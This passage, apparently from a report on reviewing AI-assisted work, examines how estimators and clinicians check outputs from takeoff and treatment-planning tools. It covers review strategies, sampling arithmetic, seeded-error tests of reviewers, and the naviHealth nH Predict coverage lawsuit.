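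General-purpose models have particular trouble with drawn symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 floor plans. The best model overall got the exact number of doors on 39% of the plans and windows on 34%. It did so for bedrooms, which often have a printed label, on 89%. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

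### How long checking takes

In *Togal.AI vs On-Screen Takeoff*, Marulanda, Lines and colleagues report that Togal.AI took about 71% less time than a conventional measuring program. In March 2025, one first-time user measured floor plans of a fire station and a hotel with both programs. Togal.AI left roof projections out of the building's footprint, counted some windows as doors and marked a planter as a wall. After corrections, nearly all of its quantities were within 5% of the conventional ones. The tool's maker publishes the paper on its website and describes it as peer-reviewed, but doesn't name a journal.

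The saving would be smaller on a real job. The user knew which quantities to correct because they differed by 5% or more from the conventional measurements. An estimator who had to make those measurements first would lose the time the tool saved. The researchers also noticed a tendency to trust the AI, and the user changed some of the conventional measurements when the AI's tracing looked better.

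Chau, Wang and Seni (2026) heard about the same problem in interviews with 12 professional estimators from eight US firms for *AI integration in construction cost estimation*. They call it the "verification paradox" because estimators have to repeat the takeoff by hand to validate the AI's output, which cancels out the time saved. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is. *Integrating AI in Construction Estimation Education* (Zhao, Lin and Na, 2025) found that Togal.AI made tasks 51% faster and measurements 20% more accurate in an undergraduate estimating course, but interviews raised concerns that over-reliance might hinder critical thinking.

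None of these studies measured how many of an AI tool's errors estimators find, and it appears no other published experiment has either. *Comparative Analysis of Manual, BIM-Based, and AI-Assisted Quantity Takeoff* (2026) proposes a way to compare error types and human corrections, but demonstrates it on an illustrative house. Anyone planning a review therefore has to assume a detection rate until the firm has measured its own.

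### A $10 million estimate and five hours to review it

Suppose a $10 million estimate has 400 lines. The 40 largest carry $8 million, or $200,000 each, and the other 360 carry $2 million, or about $5,600 each. All the rates in this example are assumptions. Each line has a 5% chance of being wrong by 20%, so the expected gross error is

$10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = $100,000.

"Gross" means that overestimates and underestimates add up instead of cancelling. The reviewer has 300 minutes, fully corrects every error she finds and doesn't introduce errors into correct lines.

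She could skim all 400 lines at 45 seconds each, which takes 300 minutes. If skimming finds 30% of the errors, $70,000 of error remains.

Alternatively, she could spend six minutes on each of the 40 large lines, which takes 240 minutes, and use the last hour to check 10 small lines equally carefully. Suppose a six-minute check finds 80% of errors. The large lines contain $80,000 of expected error and the small ones $20,000, or about $56 per line. What remains is

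- large lines: $80,000 × 0.20 = $16,000
- small lines: $20,000 − (10 × $56 × 0.80) ≈ $19,600

or about $35,600 in total, roughly half as much as after skimming.

However, concentrating on the large lines finds fewer errors. On average, 20 of the 400 lines are wrong, and only two of those are large. Skimming finds about six of the 20, while concentrating on the large lines finds about two. A manager who judged reviewers by how many corrections they made would therefore prefer skimming, even though it leaves twice as much money at risk.

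The last hour of review removes little expected error in either case. Ten careful checks of small lines would remove about $440 in that hour, while skimming 80 small lines would remove about $1,300.

### When skimming does better

The advantage of checking the large lines depends on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Error left after skimming | Error left after checking large lines first |
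|---|---|---|
| No change | $70,000 | $35,600 |
| A careful check finds 40% of errors instead of 80% | $70,000 | $67,800 |
| Skimming finds 60% of errors instead of 30% | $40,000 | $35,600 |
| The 40 largest lines carry $4 million instead of $8 million | $70,000 | $66,700 |
| Small lines have a 20% chance of error instead of 5% | $112,000 | $94,200 |
| A careful check takes 20 minutes instead of 6 | $70,000 | $76,000 |

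The last row shows the effect of the verification paradox on the plan. When each check takes 20 minutes, the reviewer reaches only 15 of the large lines and would do better to skim the whole estimate. The two approaches break even at about 16 minutes per check. Linking each quantity to the drawing could therefore help more than extra review time, if it brings the check below that point.

The assumed error rate, a 5% chance of a 20% error, may also be too low given Handoff-H1's results. If every line were twice as likely to be wrong, both methods would leave twice as much error, but their ranking wouldn't change.

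Small errors in the same direction can add up. In the test by Sadeh and colleagues, 12 of the 15 areas came out below the contractor's figure, and the median difference was −3.4%. A reviewer could reasonably leave a 3% difference alone on any one line, but if every line in the $10 million estimate were 3% low, the total would be $300,000 short, three times the gross error in the example. She should note the direction of every difference, including those too small to correct. If nearly all the ceiling areas are low, the tool may be measuring to the wrong edge of the walls, and she can correct them all together.

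### Ranking lines by value and risk

Real lines differ in both price and risk. A reviewer can compare them by estimating how much error a minute of checking removes:

error removed per minute = value × chance of error × size of error × detection rate ÷ minutes needed.

The size of an error is a fraction of the line's value. In the original example, a careful check removes about $267 of error per minute on a large line and $7 on a small one. If the estimate also includes $150,000 of plumbing fixtures with a 5% chance of error and $60,000 of exterior cladding with a 20% chance, the cladding should be checked first, all else being equal, because 60,000 × 0.20 = 12,000 and 150,000 × 0.05 = 7,500. These percentages are invented, but Chicelli and colleagues found a similar contrast. On a combined score for finding and measuring items, their system got 94 out of 100 for plumbing and 65 for cladding.

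A firm without its own error records could start with a vendor's guidance. ConstructConnect's *The Preconstruction Playbook* recommends spot-checking standard rooms and walls on clean plans, and fully reviewing irregular shapes and revised drawings. It also recommends always reviewing material specifications and scope boundaries. These priorities are sensible, though ConstructConnect sells takeoff software.

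Ranking by price can miss underpriced work, because the prices come from the proposal under review. If the tool prices $300,000 of structural steel at $30,000, the steel drops out of the 40 largest lines and may not get a careful check. The reviewer can avoid this by ranking each package of work by its proposed price or the price she would expect from similar buildings, whichever is larger.

### When the system is confidently wrong

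Some tools give each line a confidence score, but a reviewer who checks only the lines with low scores will miss any errors in the rest. Suppose a tool marks 100 of the 400 lines as doubtful, and those include 12 of the 20 wrong lines. A reviewer who checks all 100 and finds 80% of their errors catches about 10. The tool didn't mark the other eight wrong lines, so spending more time on the doubtful lines won't help her find them.

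Errors made with high confidence may also be the most expensive. If a tool reads a 1:100 drawing as 1:50, every length will be half its true value and every area a quarter. The walls are still easy to trace, so the tool could give every measurement a high confidence score.

Even if the reviewer opens a line where the AI's estimate is confident, she may check it less carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall. Fact-checking is very different from estimating, but a reviewer with 400 lines to check has at least as much reason to save effort.

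McClintock and Langridge warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that AI trained on past projects may learn the optimism in them and underestimate costs, while its results look internally consistent. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. If it does happen, ranking lines by how unusual they look would miss the underpriced ones, because their prices would look normal.

A reviewer can guard against all of this by choosing some lines at random, whatever their price or score.

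### What a random sample can show

Suppose 5% of the lines are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen line is right is 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if a reviewer checks 59 random lines and finds no errors, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. For a group of only 360 small lines, checking about 54 would be enough.

This assumes that her check finds every error in the lines she samples. If it finds only a share d of them, she needs enough lines, n, to satisfy

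(1 − 0.05 × d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, n rises from 59 to 74. If they catch 30%, the rate assumed for skimming, n rises to 199. A clean sample from a careless reviewer is therefore weak evidence about the tool, and a firm has to measure its reviewers' detection rates before it can interpret the result.

Checking 59 lines at six minutes each would take almost six hours, longer than the whole review in the example. She can check 10 lines in an hour, but if all 10 are right, she can conclude only that the error rate is below about 26%. The RICS standard sets no sample size, so a firm could take 10 lines from each estimate and call it a sample without learning much about any one estimate.

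The firm can learn more by combining estimates. Ten random lines from each of six estimates make 60, enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 5% across that group of jobs. The jobs have to be similar, and the firm should start a new sample when the tool's maker releases a new version. Results from offices measured with the old version may not apply to a hospital measured with the new one.

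Even a good tool, with a true error rate of 1%, will pass this test only about 55% of the time, because the other samples of 59 lines will contain at least one error. A single error raises the upper limit to about 8%. The reviewer should then look for the cause, because a wrong wall height or an outdated price list will usually affect other lines.

The result also measures the share of lines that are wrong, not the dollar value of the errors. An error rate just under 5% still allows 17 wrong lines among the 360 small ones. That is tolerable at $5,600 a line, so sampling suits the small lines, while the large ones get individual checks.

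### Finding a line that isn't there

Skimming, careful checking and random sampling cover only the lines already in the estimate, so they cannot catch a missing item, such as a retaining wall the tool left out. One such omission could easily cost more than the total error remaining in the example.

To find items missing from the estimate, the reviewer has to start from the drawings and the specification. She goes through them sheet by sheet and marks each element when she finds a line that prices it or a written exclusion that covers it. Anything still unmarked at the end may be missing. For instance, she might find a line for the concrete in a retaining wall but none for the drainage behind it.

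Detail drawings and notes deserve particular attention. Chicelli and colleagues show a footing detail in which one block of notes leads to quantities in three parts of the estimate, though the sheet states none of those quantities. Marulanda and colleagues found that Togal.AI could not include items that appeared only in legends or plan notes. Shading the areas the tool has measured would not reveal these items.

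A full reverse check of a large building could take longer than the rest of the review, so the reviewer can instead pick rooms and details at random and trace everything in them. If she traces 20 randomly chosen items and finds them all in the estimate, the same sampling arithmetic lets her conclude that fewer than about 14% are missing. That is a weak result, so the quick comparison with the client's brief should come first.

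In the worked example, the last hour would be better spent on a reverse check for missing items than on 10 small lines. If there is a 10% chance that the estimate leaves out a $100,000 item, and the check would find it half the time, the check removes $5,000 of expected error, compared with about $440 from reviewing the small lines. The firm would have to pay for random sampling separately, as a cost of monitoring the tool.

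The reviewer will probably miss things in this direction too, since the professionals found only 66% of the items in the house plans. A second takeoff tool could help by listing what it finds in the same drawings, and she could then decide which of the extra items belong in the price. The list could be useful even if its quantities were poor, because at this stage she only needs to know that the retaining wall exists.

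## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The plans for reviewing the $10 million estimate relied on assumed detection rates. A firm can measure its own rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in an estimate and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Why accuracy on ordinary work says little

Suppose a surveyor is given 100 prices to review, two of which are wrong. If she accepts them all without looking, she is right about 98. A colleague who checks the same prices, finds both errors and wrongly flags five correct prices is right about only 95. Ranking them by accuracy would put the first surveyor ahead, even though her detection rate is 0% and her colleague's is 100%.

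Two errors are also too few to measure detection, because a reviewer who catches each error half the time will still catch both a quarter of the time. At this error rate, the firm would need about 1,000 prices to get 20 errors, and it would have to know the correct value of all 1,000 to identify them. If the firm seeds the errors itself, it already knows where they are.

### A test procedure

1. List the errors that matter. The firm can draw on past claims, corrections to earlier estimates and the tool's known weaknesses. The list might include a missing retaining wall, a wall height of 3.0 m instead of 3.6 m and a price from last year's list, with the likely cost of each.

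2. Seed realistic versions of these errors at known places. The firm should start with an estimate it has already checked carefully and copy mistakes the tool has really made. To seed an omission, it deletes the line. To seed a wrong height, it changes the input and lets the tool recalculate, so that all the affected lines agree with one another.

3. Include correct cases. Most lines should be right, and some estimates should have no seeded errors at all, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything will look perfect. When she flags a supposedly correct line, someone should check it before counting a false alarm. She may have found a real error.

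4. Keep reviewers unaware of the target. They can know that the firm runs tests, but not which errors to expect or how many, since learning the target was enough to make one of the radiotherapy physicists start checking margins.

5. Use normal time limits and equipment. If surveyors usually get two hours for 400 lines, they should get two hours in the test. With unlimited time, the test would measure what they can find, which may be much more than they do find.

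6. Compare the reviewed estimates with unaided work and with the system alone. Each surveyor should price some buildings unaided and review the tool's proposals for others, in an order that varies between surveyors so that practice doesn't favour either method. This comparison needs proposals without seeded errors, which would make the tool look worse than it is.

7. Measure the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the size of the error that remains and the time taken. A surveyor who raises 840 m² of plasterboard to 900 m² when the right answer is 1,008 m² has detected the error but left 64% of it. The firm should also count the correct lines that reviewers changed for the worse, since the break-even condition for review depends on them.

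### How much 20 seeded errors can show

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her measured detection rate is 80%, but her true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here that comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. She could be missing one error in 12 or two in five. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to 71–87%.

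A test with 20 errors is enough to detect very poor review but not to choose between two reasonable designs. Reviewers might catch 16 of 20 errors with one screen layout and 12 of 20 with another, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if both layouts worked equally well.

The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 16 errors she caught were as follows.

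| Type of error | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| Wrong price | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Missing item | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
| All | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |

She checks the items in the estimate well but often misses omissions. The firm should add a reverse check from the drawings, a need it could not have identified from the 80% figure alone.

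### Why 100 judgements may count as 20

A firm might ask five surveyors to review the same 20 errors and treat the results as 100 judgements. But a careful surveyor tends to be careful throughout, so her 20 judgements resemble one another. A common correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where n is now the total number of judgements, m is the number from each reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the 100 judgements are worth about 100 ÷ 4.8, or 21. Ten surveyors with ten errors each would be worth about 36. Even this is optimistic, because it ignores the fact that some errors are hard for everyone.

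Published studies often don't account for several reviewers judging the same cases. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that automated plans were rated better than manual ones in 45 of 60 reviews, but those reviews came from three doctors judging plans for the same 20 patients. If the 60 reviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share favoring automated plans would be 63–84%. If the three doctors always agreed, the result would be equivalent to 15 of 20 independent reviews, and the interval would be 53–89%.

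The firm should also report each reviewer's results separately. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two radiation oncologists compared automated and manual plans for the same eight tumours in the outer part of the lung. One preferred the automated plan in five cases and the other in three, a difference that their 50% average would hide.

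### Why people miss rare errors

Errors are much more common in a test with 20 errors in 100 lines than in a good tool's output, and people are better at finding common things than rare ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual search tasks, such as looking for a letter T among Ls or a knife in an X-rayed bag. Making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Real targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

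Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before saying that a target was there. People did not get reliably worse at telling targets from other objects.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It measures the ability to tell targets apart, called sensitivity, as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

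where z here converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who finds 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct lines has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Suppose errors become rare and she grows more reluctant to flag anything, until she flags only 1.5% of correct lines. With the same d′, her detection rate falls to about 65%. She is no less able than before, but she now misses 35% of errors instead of 10%.

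Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy.

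The size of the effect in estimating is unknown, because checking a quantity against a drawing is a different task from spotting a knife. But a firm that wants a realistic detection rate should keep seeded errors rare and hold back the results until the test is over. If 1% of lines contain a seeded error, a test with 20 errors needs 2,000 lines, or five estimates of 400 lines, which takes each surveyor ten hours to review. A shorter test with more errors per estimate can still compare two review designs, but it will probably overstate the detection rate.

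### Seeding errors during live work

Airports have long used threat image projection to test security officers during normal work. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other banned item to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer spots the item, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. The airport records the share of these items each officer finds. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again if their share falls below a minimum.

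In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 X-ray images containing projected threats. Officers there normally detected 88% of projected threats, but 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with the threat in a bag. If officers recognise the fakes, the 88% overstates how many real weapons they would find. Reviewers could likewise recognise a seeded error in an estimate from a suspiciously round number or a recent entry in the file's edit history.

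Seeding can also change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters and added pictures that always contained a target. This improved detection in the ordinary pictures. But when students were looking for two different letters and the added pictures contained only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. A firm that seeds only wrong door counts may therefore improve the checking of doors but not of anything else. It would also overestimate its general detection rate.

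The evidence on whether seeding improves professional work is mixed. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The main reason to seed an estimate with errors is therefore to measure how well reviewers catch them.

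### Removing the errors and protecting reviewers

It is safest to test reviewers on copies of past estimates, because a seeded error in live work could reach a client. If the firm does seed live work, someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the changes and reverse them after the review, and the software should block the estimate from being issued until that person has done so. The firm should then compare the result with a clean copy, because one wrong input can alter dozens of lines. The only differences should be the reviewer's own corrections. A firm shouldn't seed an estimate just before a bid deadline, and a hospital should keep seeded plans out of any system that can send them to a treatment machine.

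Reviewers should agree to the testing in advance. They need to know roughly how often it happens, what the firm records and who will see their results, but not when the next test is. Knowing about the tests may make them a little more careful than usual, but that is better than deceiving them.

The firm should not use the results to set pay or discipline people. A surveyor who catches 12 of 20 errors may be no worse than one who catches 16. If her job depends on the score, she also has a reason to flag everything, or to hunt for signs of seeding instead of real mistakes. The firm does need to respond when a reviewer repeatedly misses serious errors, and it can have a colleague check her work while she gets more training.

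### Whether people judge real work differently

Tests on copies are also limited because the reviewer's answer has no consequences. A 2021 study in Nature Medicine by Chris McIntosh and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared judgements made in simulation and in practice. Their software drafted radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, based on the plans of 99 earlier patients. Doctors then chose between the software's plan and a human planner's without knowing which was which.

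Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, reports that doctors preferred the software's plan 83% of the time for 50 patients who had already been treated, but 61% of the time for 50 patients about to start treatment. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop (p = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare), but its size is uncertain because each group had only about 50 patients, and the 95% interval is roughly 5 to 39 percentage points.

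Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, told Borfitz that when the two plans were similar in quality, doctors seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. This is plausible because doctors could recognise a familiar dose pattern even without knowing who had made each plan. But the two groups also contained different patients, and Hospital Healthcare reports that the researchers could not fully explain the change.

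Later trials provide only limited support. In *A blinded clinical study* (2023), van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues reported that clinicians in Groningen preferred software-drafted proton therapy plans for 10 of 10 past patients but only 5 of 8 new ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The full paper, *Clinical implementation of deep learning robust IMPT planning in oropharyngeal cancer patients* (2024), combined both groups and found the software's plans better than or comparable to manual ones in 92% of patients.

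A trial in Heidelberg shows how much doctors' judgments of a plan depend on the question they are asked, though it used only new patients and so can't show a change from simulation. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) had doctors compare automated and conventional plans for 22 patients without knowing which was which. The doctors judged 19 of the automated plans (86%) acceptable. When asked to compare the two plans, they preferred the conventional one for 11 patients and the automated one for 4, called them equivalent for 6 and rejected both for 1. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that in routine work, doctors often see a single plan and only decide whether it is acceptable.

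The main reason for preferring the conventional plans was that the automated targets were smaller, with a median volume of 54 cm³ compared with 68 cm³ for the conventional targets. Doctors rated target coverage as good in all 22 automated plans and in 19 of the conventional ones. But as with the undersized margins, good coverage does not show that a target is large enough. Smaller targets are not necessarily wrong, though, and the people drawing the conventional targets sometimes had extra scans.

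None of these trials planted errors, so they measure preference rather than error detection. Reviewers might be more careful when a real patient or bid is at stake, or less careful because they have other work waiting. A firm can find out only by comparing results from copies with those from some live work.

### What usage logs can reveal

Once a tool is in use, it can record how many proposals reviewers accept, how many they edit and how long they take. These records take almost no effort to collect but are hard to interpret without a seeded test, in which known errors are deliberately added to the proposals.

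Suppose reviewers flag 4% of lines. That share depends on the tool's error rate (e), the reviewers' detection rate (d) and their false alarm rate (a):

share flagged = e·d + (1 − e)·a.

Very different situations can produce the same 4%.

| Tool's error rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of lines that are wrong and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 16% |
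| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

A seeded test lets the firm estimate the tool's error rate, e, from the share of lines reviewers flag: e = (share flagged − a) ÷ (d − a), where d is the share of seeded errors they catch and a is the share of correct lines they flag. If reviewers flag 4% of all lines, catch 80% of seeded errors and flag 1% of correct lines, the tool's error rate is about 3 ÷ 79, or 3.8%. The 58–92% interval for detection gives an error rate between 3.3% and 5.3%. This works only if reviewers find real errors about as often as seeded ones.

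A high acceptance rate is ambiguous here, as it was in the autocontouring survey, so it helps to compare some of the accepted work with work done by hand. A hospital in Groningen did this. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 28 months, a review team accepted all 78 plans that software had drafted and planners had adjusted. For every fifth patient, 16 in all, a planner also made a separate plan by hand. The manual plans met every clinical goal for all 16 patients, and the software-based plans did so for 14, but the software-based plans gave a lower dose to the spinal cord and salivary glands. An estimating firm could similarly have a surveyor price every twentieth job from scratch.

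Edit rates have the same weakness, because they count changes without showing whether the changes helped. In Groningen, planners spent about two hours adjusting each of the software's drafts. After the adjustments, 69 of 78 patients had plans that met the goal for the areas at risk of hidden spread, up from 61. The adjustments also lowered the predicted risk of side effects, but by so little that the researchers doubt it mattered to patients. The hospital did not record the actual time spent on each plan, so it can't tell which edits were worth the effort. A firm that records its edits to compare them with final costs should therefore also record the time and reason for each one.

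Review times are most useful when they are very short. A surveyor who approves 400 lines in ten minutes has spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each and cannot have checked them against the drawings. A long review time is weaker evidence that she checked them, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Detection can also change when review time does not. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, the extra pictures raised detection from 68% to 76%, but students took no longer to decide that a picture contained no target.

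If edits and review times both fall over several months, the tool may have improved, the surveyors may have become quicker at checking, or they may have stopped looking closely. The logs can't show which of these happened, so the fall is a good reason to run another test with seeded errors.

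## Workload, targets and skill once the system is in use

Reviewers can do well on a seeded test when their firm introduces a tool and review much less effectively a year later, even if the procedure hasn't changed. By then they may have more jobs to review and less recent practice at doing the work themselves. They will also have learned whether the firm makes it easier to accept a proposal than to reject one.

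### How saved time turns into less review

Suppose a surveyor needs 40 hours to price a building by hand. With a takeoff tool, she needs 6 hours to set up the job and price the unusual items, and 10 hours to check 400 lines at 90 seconds each. She can then finish two and a half estimates in a 40-hour week instead of one. If her manager asks for four or five, she has to spend less time checking each one, because she can't produce an estimate without the 6 hours of setup and pricing.

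The table assumes that each estimate contains 20 wrong lines, spread evenly, and that she finds 80% of the errors in the lines she checks.

| Estimates per week | Hours left to check each one | Lines checked, out of 400 | Errors that get through per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 160 | 54 |
| 5 | 2 | 80 | 84 |

Doubling the output from 2.5 to 5 estimates lets through more than eight times as many errors. The surveyor could reduce the cost of these errors by checking the most expensive lines first, but the firm has still given up most of its review without deciding to. Nobody may notice for a long time, because a client can see that an estimate arrived on time but not how many lines she checked.

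Programmers often review one another's code before using it, so software development offers some evidence of how growing output affects reviewers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, which drafts code. Output rose, mostly among less experienced contributors. Experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

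These figures are a poor forecast for a surveying firm because code review differs from signed professional work. Automated tests catch some mistakes in code, teams can often correct the rest after release, and reviewers seldom risk losing a professional licence. Estimators also have to meet bid deadlines, while an open-source project can let unreviewed code wait.

### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

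If a tool requires a reason for each changed figure, and each reason takes three minutes to write, a surveyor who corrects 20 lines finishes an hour later than a colleague who corrects none. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people who had to supply the right value rejected fewer wrong figures. Surveyors may be more conscientious, but a firm that counts finished jobs gives them a reason to ignore small doubts.

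The pressure is stronger if managers judge reviewers by how closely their decisions match the system's estimate. Journalists and a lawsuit allege that this happened at naviHealth, a US company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital.

### What nH Predict does

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought the company in 2020. It renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

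The company's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home and predicts a discharge date. It uses details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT described the tool in a March 2023 story, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

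One of the patients in the story, Frances Walter, was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. The tool estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes showed she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for cover. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

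In this case a doctor did refer to the estimate when judging whether a patient qualified. But the insurer was Security Health Plan, and the events took place in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. A single case also can't show how often this happened.

### The alleged 1% target

STAT later reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. *Denied by AI*, the series' Online Journalism Awards entry, says employees were under pressure to follow the projections almost exactly or be fired. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says internal documents showed the target was for 2023.

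Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the allegations about the target and discipline but cites STAT for both, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

A target of this kind would leave staff very little room. Suppose a member of staff follows 50 patients whose projected stays average 17 days, or 850 days in total. One per cent of that is 8.5 days, so a single patient who needs two extra weeks would put her over the target unless others left early.

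It would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff try to end each stay near the projected date, the recorded stays will match the projections even when patients needed longer. A surveying firm would have the same problem if it rewarded surveyors for staying within 1% of the tool's proposal and then measured the tool's accuracy against their final estimates.

### What the company answers

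UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals, follow patients through their stay. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. Coordinators can approve a longer stay but can't deny one. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. The company says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

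About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and the company has about 122 medical directors. It has offered documents to show that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that these were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care.

That argument overlooks how an estimate can affect a case before the physician sees it. The tool helps determine when a coordinator reviews a case, and she then either approves more days or refers it to the physician. If her performance rating depended on the projected date, she would have a reason to refer more patients, even if the physician never saw the projection. The company could therefore be right that a physician made every denial, and the estimate could still have influenced which patients faced one. The court has not yet weighed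 the evidence on whether this happened.

### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, which depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The order settles only what the plaintiffs may see and expressly defers the question of whether the tool decided coverage.

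| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company answers | What the court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict decide coverage? | Yes, in place of doctors | No, physicians made every denial | Nothing yet |
| Did managers hold staff to the estimate? | Yes, with a 1% target and discipline | Denies it | Nothing yet, but has ordered the release of staff records |
| Were most denials wrong? | Yes, over 90% were reversed on appeal | Denies it | Nothing yet |

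The denials in the table come from UnitedHealth Group's latest formal reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

The reversal rate in the last allegation covers only the denials that people appealed, and it measures decisions about cover, not predictions of how long someone will stay. News reports often wrongly describe it as a "90% error rate" for the algorithm. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its source is a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

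HEALTH CARE un-covered reports better figures for requests for advance approval across all Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 9.6% of all denials were wrong (12% × 80%). The true share could be far higher, because nobody independently reviewed the 88% that patients did not appeal.

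The March order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which states that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool in 2019. The increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone, because the insurer began using the company and the tool at the same time and, as UnitedHealth Group points out, the report also discusses other automated tools.

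The plaintiffs need the court to certify a class before they can sue on behalf of other patients, and as of early October 2026 it has not done so. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they have until 31 December to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because in September the judge extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

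### Whether professionals lose skill

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away a person's practice at a task but still relies on them to step in when it fails. The most widely discussed recent evidence on this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

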